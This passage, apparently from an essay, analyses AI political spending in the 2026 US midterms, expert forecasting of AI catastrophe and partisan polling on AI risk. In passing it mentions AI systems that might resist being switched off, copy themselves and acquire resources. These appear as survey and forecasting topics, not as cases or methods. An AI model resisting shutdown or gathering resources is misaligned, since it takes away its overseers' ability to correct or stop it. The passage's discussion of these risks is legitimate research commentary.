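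The biggest fight took place inside one party. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures add up to. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

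Totals for the whole campaign differ much more, because they cover different groups, contests and dates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a count by the technology site TechCrunch, and NDTV Profit published figures after the election. The widest total, in White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, includes the cryptocurrency industry. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counts AI money separately.

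| Whose count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, from federal records to late October | Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| TechCrunch, via UA.News | Leading the Future, primaries | $27.4 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, via Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, whole campaign | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit, from the group's own numbers | Public First, whole campaign | More than $63 million |

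NDTV Profit's two figures add up to about $117 million, compared with the tracker's $79 million. They differ probably in part because the tracker leaves out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85%), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of 17 (59%) for Public First. But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won without help, so the comparison is very weak evidence of what voters thought of either side. Public First's winners included Manny Rutinel, who championed state AI laws in Colorado's legislature before unseating a Republican congressman.

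The industry's most conspicuous defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, count $4.8 million in support for Graham from two committees tied to Leading the Future. White's figure is nearly $4.1 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives just over $2 million, but for only one of the committees.

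### Both parties took the money

Leading the Future and Public First each ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, whereas one might expect each network to support only one party if AI had already become a party issue. According to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help the Democrat Melissa Bean win a primary in Illinois. It also spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear-related risks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican.

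This is only weak evidence against the view that the parties have fully taken sides, because industries that want favours from Congress often pay both parties, even on issues where the parties disagree. The money also doesn't reliably buy agreement. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors oppose.

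The donors lean further to one side than their networks do. Miller and colleagues count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz over the campaign, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, also mostly for Republican campaigns. Leading the Future had only one named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, who distanced himself from the group in mid-October and said he would not donate again. Jacobson and colleagues include who speaks for an issue among the things that can make it partisan. By that measure, Conway's departure matters more than the cheques to Bean and Panetta.

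### A Democratic wave

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, which makes it hard to isolate any effect of AI. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Voters who thought the economy was bad supported Democrats, and CBS News called the result a referendum on Trump. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* reports similar findings from an Associated Press survey of more than 100,000 voters, most of whom said inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship.

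South Carolina's result looks less remarkable beside other Senate races. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Republican, Roger Marshall, and he also lost. In Texas, where the Republican lost too, White lists $1.4 million from the cryptocurrency industry and nothing from AI groups. Graham's donors may have hurt her, but Republicans without them also lost in states nearly as conservative.

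Republicans whom Public First supported did no better. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he later lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network supported them, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those Leading the Future supported.

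Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as one would expect from the leader of the rival network. But some Republicans who work with the industry drew a similar lesson. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to.

### What the advertisements were about

The super PAC Leading the Future planned from the start to run advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Voters could therefore see the advertisements without learning that there was a dispute over AI safety.

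Candidates who did raise AI talked mostly about its more immediate effects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties ran on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But one Kansas advertisement, from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, appealed directly to party loyalty. It promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, would regulate it "for their benefit".

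In exit polling, most voters who opposed having a data centre nearby voted Democratic, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, but most Republicans also opposed one nearby and still voted for their party. In a separate exit poll for NBC, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Neither result measured what voters thought about extinction.

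### Since the election

Democratic committee chairs can now hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but the party needs Republican votes to pass laws. Its 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override Trump's veto. The most visible work on AI in the new Congress will therefore probably be Democrats questioning Trump's officials and the companies close to him. That could make AI look more partisan to voters even if the two parties are quietly drafting bills together.

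There was still some agreement across party lines in November, when the governors asked Congress to let the federal government oversee national and international risks while states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Jacobson and colleagues might call this subsystem shopping. Republican governors can disagree with the White House without sounding like Democrats when the argument is about the powers of states.

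China has also divided Republicans. Lau and colleagues report that Trump's officials had approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but that after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings in China, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, joined the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, in supporting tighter limits. In this case, members of both parties used the argument from China to restrain an AI company.

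State politics may have the opposite effect. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. If most new AI laws come from those states, defending state laws against Washington will start to look like a Democratic cause, and Braun and Cox will find it harder to keep doing so.

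## The case that the loyalties that matter are inside the AI field

People in the AI field had been arguing for decades before Braun and Cox joined the argument. Those who think loyalty to a camp within the field matters more than loyalty to a party would expect the conferences someone attends to predict their p(doom) better than their vote does.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking the same people for their camp, their party and their p(doom). The claim is also partly true by definition, because shared beliefs help to hold a camp together, so membership is bound to predict them, much as belonging to a church predicts belief in God. It is harder to tell whether membership changes people's estimates, so that someone with the same evidence but different friends would give a different number.

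Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the camps to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members were optimistic about technology and wanted to speed up the development of superhuman machines. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, also belonged. Yudkowsky ended up trying to stop the kind of machine that Legg set out to build. American party politics is unlikely to explain their split, since Legg is a New Zealander.

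### What the camps say about one another

Safety advocates worry mainly that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what people want. A system with other aims might resist being switched off, and the mistake of building it might be impossible to undo. Safety advocates often accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives for money, but many of them work at those companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the companies do more and more of the research on making models safe. Some campaigners outside the companies call this "safetywashing", because a company can point to its safety research while building more powerful models as fast as before. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, used to work on environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that "we shouldn't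 trust industry", citing Exxon's lies about fossil fuels.

AI ethics scholars study harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, badly paid data work and the copying of artists' work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers, exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted people from what companies were doing to workers and artists. Safety advocates usually answer that governments can deal with both problems, and that a future danger can still be real.

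Accelerationists think delay also harms people, because slower progress means later cures and less growth. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists supported, as did bootleggers who profited from the ban. He thought some safety advocates were sincere, but said that executives who asked for regulation wanted protection from smaller rivals, and that people paid to spread alarm were probably bootleggers too. The charge against the executives is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. David Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, while advising the White House. Andreessen's critics point out that he invests in AI companies.

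Populist critics care most about who will own AI and who will lose out because of it. Some claim to speak for a party's voters without the support of its leaders. Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any "access, visibility, or influence in the White House" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Most of these accusations could be true without affecting the probability of a catastrophe. An investor has a financial reason to give a low estimate, and a researcher funded by safety grants has a reason to give a high one, but either could be right. It is more useful to see what members of different camps do when they have to listen to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has arranged such exchanges twice.

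### A tournament that changed few minds

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. All participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the institute offered prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

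A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar and the institute give these medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
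| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they were unlikely to be proved wrong about the distant future. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is ambiguous, because someone who honestly expects dangerous AI in 2050 will also give a low probability for 2024. The second is harder to explain as good forecasting,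 although people in many groups overestimate how many others agree with them.

The superforecasters may be a camp too. They did better at reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends would say.

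The experts also weren't a fair sample of people who know about AI. Readers of the announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that after so much time on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was hype. His account appears in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten.

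The wording of the questions may also matter. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among participants used to probabilities. Both groups answered the same questions, so wording doesn't easily explain the gap between them, but it is a reason not to take either median too literally.

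### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the tournament had to divide their attention among 59 questions, so perhaps they never worked out why they disagreed about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. It published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

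*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which the gap between AI risk sceptics and worried participants shrank only a little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason for the change. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the initial gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

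The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The expected change is small partly because of arithmetic, though expecting so little from seven years of evidence can look like stubbornness.

One crux was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Let x be their estimate if it does not happen. To be consistent, their present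 estimate must be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.091%.

A positive finding would make the sceptics ten times as worried, but they did not expect one and thought it 99% likely that their worry would hardly change.

The sceptics were also less dismissive of the danger than their 0.12% estimate suggests. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. People defending a team's position would be unlikely to concede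 that the other side was nearly right about the danger and wrong mainly about the date.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. These are differences in worldview, although people can choose a worldview because it supports the conclusion they want. One reader asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one. That would be a good test, but the project did not include it.

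### How the early forecasts turned out

Both experiments have ended, the tournament a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, and most still had not changed their minds. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the groups' accuracy.

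Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did reach it. On that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. This counts against the view that the worried camp was exaggerating the pace of progress. But across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

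Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. If loyalty had made one camp careless in general, its members should have made worse short-run forecasts. But someone can be careful when forecasting a test score, because any error will soon show, and much less careful when forecasting events in 2100.

### Whether knowledge explains it

Perhaps the sceptics just know less about the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

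The less worried respondents also knew fewer ideas from safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI as it becomes more capable, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

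That claim is too strong for the evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Knowing the vocabulary is also partly a sign of belonging to a particular group. Yudkowsky coined another of Field's test phrases, "coherent extrapolated volition", and few people learn it without reading him or his followers. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

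Field then gave each respondent one of four short texts about AI, chosen at random. The texts ranged from an alarming essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner to a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how studying the subject would change opinions, but the sceptics' opinions moved little more after the 80 hours they spent on it in 2023.

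At the top of the field, ignorance is an even less likely explanation for the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and nearly 100% for Yudkowsky, taken from a page kept by PauseAI. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same kind of neural network, so a gap in knowledge of the technology doesn't explain why their estimates differ.

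### Who joins

Many people enter AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so a survey of safety researchers partly reflects who chose the job. On Field's five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that was also funding Field's work. About one in ten of the people he approached replied, and those interested in safety may have been keener to reply.

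They come from a quite narrow social world. Effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, has recruited and paid for much of the field. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities, roughly 70% or more of effective altruists have for years been on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base.

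The ethics scholars are among the sharpest critics of talk about extinction, and their complaints about labour and corporate power are also recognisably left-wing, so a high p(doom) is not simply a left-wing opinion. AI researchers include so few conservatives that party can predict little among them, so a finding that camp predicts their p(doom) better than party does might not hold among voters.

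The field does criticise itself. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in it what mistakes the movement had made, one of the most common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. The sceptics of 2023 disliked the same thing. Members of a camp held together only by loyalty would be less likely to raise their opponents' complaint themselves. But this is a criticism of how the movement argues, and someone can make it without lowering their p(doom).

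### Whether a shared conclusion is tribal

If loyalty explains the camps, we would expect people's estimates to change after they join, and those who change back to lose friends or work. If selection explains the camps, we would expect people to hold their estimates before they join. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow people from before they entered the field until after they left, and no such study seems to exist. The experiments do provide at least some evidence about failure to agree, which people often take as proof of bias.

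The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's final estimates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Without it, two honest people with no tribal loyalties can look at the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose one gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other 20%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 1% and the second to about 71%, which widens the gap from about 20 points to 70.

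Stubbornness is common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that, among scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The AI sceptics and worriers were perhaps more stubborn than most, but not strangely so.

The best evidence for loyalty is that both groups in 2023 considered whether their own peers would change their minds a highly informative crux. A loyal member would wait for the group to move, but so would a sensible person who assumed that colleagues who changed their minds had probably learned something. One participant in the 2022 tournament blamed strong team identities for "tribal stubbornness", while another remembered teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. If anonymity was common, fear of losing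 friends can't explain much of why people refused to change their minds, though they may also be loyal to their self-image.

Safety advocates can fairly reply to the charge of tribalism that people who study a question for years often come to agree because the evidence points one way. Nearly all lung specialists think smoking causes cancer, and their agreement isn't considered tribal. But most lung specialists did not choose medicine because they already feared cigarettes, and they can check their belief against decades of data on deaths. The reply works better for someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who spent a career building neural networks before he began warning about them, than for someone who read Eliezer Yudkowsky at nineteen and went straight into the field.

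A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary added that the two sides have unequal stakes. If the worried camp is right, its members are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster who raised her estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, felt some of this pressure after the tournament. He found no good excuse for ignoring the results and lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still several times the AI experts' median. He said he could not intuitively accept a lower number, and that the forecasters had also refused to change their estimates.

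On this evidence, selection and different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement between the camps than loyalty does, although loyalty may help stop people from changing their minds. Selection is still a problem for anyone using the estimates. Ten safety researchers who learned the argument from the same few writers may all be honest, but their errors are likely to be correlated, so they do not provide ten independent opinions.

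## Are voters sorting by party? What the polls show

Few voters belong to a camp in the AI field, but most lean towards a party, and pollsters have asked about AI for long enough to show a trend. The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table shows the percentage of each party that chose each answer.

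| Year | More concerned: Rep. | More concerned: Dem. | Equally both: Rep. | Equally both: Dem. | More excited: Rep. | More excited: Dem. | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 40 | 48 | 14 | 21 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 41 | 50 | 13 | 19 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 31 | 40 | 9 | 12 | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 35 | 42 | 10 | 12 | Republicans by 9 |
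| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 39 | 39 | 11 | 10 | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 9 | Democrats by 7 |

From 2021 to 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, concern rose 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Over the next three years it fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten among Democrats, turning a 13-point Republican lead in concern into a seven-point Democratic one. The seven-point gap is about twice the margin of error for a difference between the parties in Pew's June survey, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

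Republican voters were therefore more worried about AI than Democratic voters at first, and in the first three years the gap was about twice as wide as it is now. By the size of the gap alone, voters were more sorted by party in 2023 than in 2026. When Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the parties were equally concerned, Democrats' concern was overtaking Republicans'.

### Who moved

The case for calling the recent shift sorting is that opinion changed mainly among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans. If people had mostly been reacting to their own experience of chatbots, or to news of accidents, one would expect every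 group, including moderates, to have moved in the same direction.

In 2023 liberal Democrats were about as concerned as Democrats in general (45% and 46%), so ideology barely predicted a Democrat's view of AI. By 2026 the share of liberal Democrats who were concerned was seven points above the party's average. Concern about AI has begun to correlate with the rest of a person's politics, which it did not do when Republicans were the more worried party.

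Opinion in the country as a whole has not spread out, so the shift is not polarisation in the strict sense. In 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, 36% felt both equally and 10% were more excited. In 2026 the figures were 52%, 37% and 9%. Republicans have not become enthusiasts either. The share of them who were more excited than concerned rose by only one point after 2023, while the share who felt both equally rose by nine.

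Pew's question about jobs shows a swing of almost the same size, but nearly all of it came from Democrats. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. Respondents were making a prediction rather than reporting a feeling, so their answers are closer to a p(doom) than answers to the question about concern are. The change could mean either that Democrats learned something about the labour market that Republicans missed, or that they picked up a view that was becoming common in their party.

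Other pollsters have found the same shift on the left. In December 2025 Fox News reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Worry rose ten points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worry about AI taking a job in their household. In the Rutgers survey, the parties swapped positions on whether AI would act in the public interest, at roughly the same time as they did in Pew's.

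### United and divided in the same week

On 17 September 2026 two websites described the Public First survey for Politico. The Blaze, a conservative site, wrote that both sides "have the same fear". Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, highlighted the finding that many people, and Trump's voters especially, also wanted to keep America's lead over other countries. Both accounts were accurate, since The Blaze was writing about the danger and Goddard about what to give up to reduce it.

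Journalists and pollsters tend to call the parties united when majorities of both give the same answer, and divided when the gap between them is wide. Both descriptions can be true of the same result. If 51% of one party and 100% of the other agree with a statement, majorities of both parties agree, but the gap between them is 49 points. The Los Angeles Times article on the AP-NORC poll opens by saying that worries about AI cross party lines. It later says that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast.

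Something similar happened with a survey from February and March 2026, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) quotes one of the centre's analysts as saying that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", which has some support, since majorities in both parties gave that answer. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* went further and claimed that on AI regulation the partisan gap "shrinks to almost nothing", although the same article gives the two figures, which are 24 points apart.

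### How the wording makes the gap

The gap between the parties in 2026 ranged from zero to 68 points, depending on the question. The next table uses surveys already mentioned and three others. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a second round of interviews in June and July. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) summarises an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. It names no pollster, which calls for some caution. The Public First figures compare Harris voters with Trump voters, and the rest compare Democrats with Republicans.

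| Answer | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Public First, in The Blaze, September | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Safety is the top priority in AI | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, in The Blaze, September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
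| Pause AI development | Public First, in The Blaze, September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 86% | 18% | 68 |

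The gap between the parties is widest when the question names a politician. In Annenberg's spring survey, it was 24 points on what the government had done and 65 on Harris and Trump. In *Trump and AI*, the gap within a single sample of voters was seven points on whether safety should come first and 68 on Trump's record. Most of the 68-point gap reflects opinion of Trump himself. 95% of the Democrats and 23% of the Republicans disapproved of his handling of the presidency in general.

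However, some Republicans in that survey believed that their priority differed from Trump's. While 73% put safety first, 42% thought that Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) must have held both views. Also, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of his AI policy.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers are counted. In the Public First survey, the two sides were level on "almost certainly". Adding people who saw a significant risk puts them nine points apart (43% and 34%), and also adding those who saw a moderate risk puts them 11 apart. YouGov's 24-point gap counts only people who chose "very serious". Some of the other Republicans probably think the risks are serious but not very serious, and counting them might narrow the gap.

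The subject matters too. In the June and July interviews, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what AI would do over ten years to six different things. These are the shares expecting a negative effect:

| Expected effect of AI on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| The accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
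| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |

The parties were furthest apart on the environment, a party dispute long before data centres became an issue, and closest on privacy and children. This seems to match what Jacobson and colleagues found among legislators, who divided by party over AI most readily where it touched an existing party dispute. The gap was only five points (41% and 36%) on AI's effect on the United States as a whole. Given the number of respondents from each party, differences of less than about seven and a half points could be due to chance, so the ordering is more reliable at the ends than in the middle.

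Democrats and Republicans can support the same AI policy for different reasons. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Yet about 60% supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party. Electricity bills and local water supplies give Republicans other reasons to support limits.

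Questions about pace give the most confusing results. When YouGov (2026) asked between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. The gap was 20 points or more in the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October. Democrats gave similar answers in both polls, so nearly all the difference is among Republicans. The break-in at Hugging Face and Trump's public resistance to a slowdown both came between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But polls with different samples and wording can also get different results when nobody has changed their mind. Only a repeat of the same question by the same pollster could distinguish between these explanations.

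### Whether belief in catastrophe has sorted

Most of these questions are about unease, remedies or politicians. There is much less evidence on catastrophe itself. When Eichen and colleagues asked in April 2025 whether AI would threaten humanity's future, the parties were seven points apart. The Public First survey found a gap of between zero and 11 points in September 2026. The two surveys differ in their wording and in how they define the two sides, so the results shouldn't be read as a trend.

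Wording changes the national total far more than party changes the answers. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on whether AI could threaten civilisation. Three polls in 2026 covered similar ground:

- Jain found in May and June that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely.
- Public First found in mid-September that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
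- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

The highest and lowest of the 2026 figures are 46 points apart, more than four times the widest party gap in the Public First answers about destroying humanity. Part of that difference may reflect a real change in opinion, because the summer's incidents came between the first poll and the others. But "likely" is a much stronger claim than "could potentially", and one would expect the same ranking from the wording alone. Respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

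Some evidence suggests that the shift Pew found extends to views on catastrophe. YouGov has reported that liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity, though it asked about worry, not probability. But the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity were an equal share of each side. That figure is probably a little too high, because some people click through online surveys without reading, and their answers add about the same number to both sides and so narrow the gap. Even so, if the most alarmed people had gathered in one party, a survey of 2,064 adults should have shown it.

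The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost nobody favours losing control of AI, so this agreement was to be expected. The parties differed on other priorities for the government. According to the Los Angeles Times, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to the environment.

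### Companies, governments and parties

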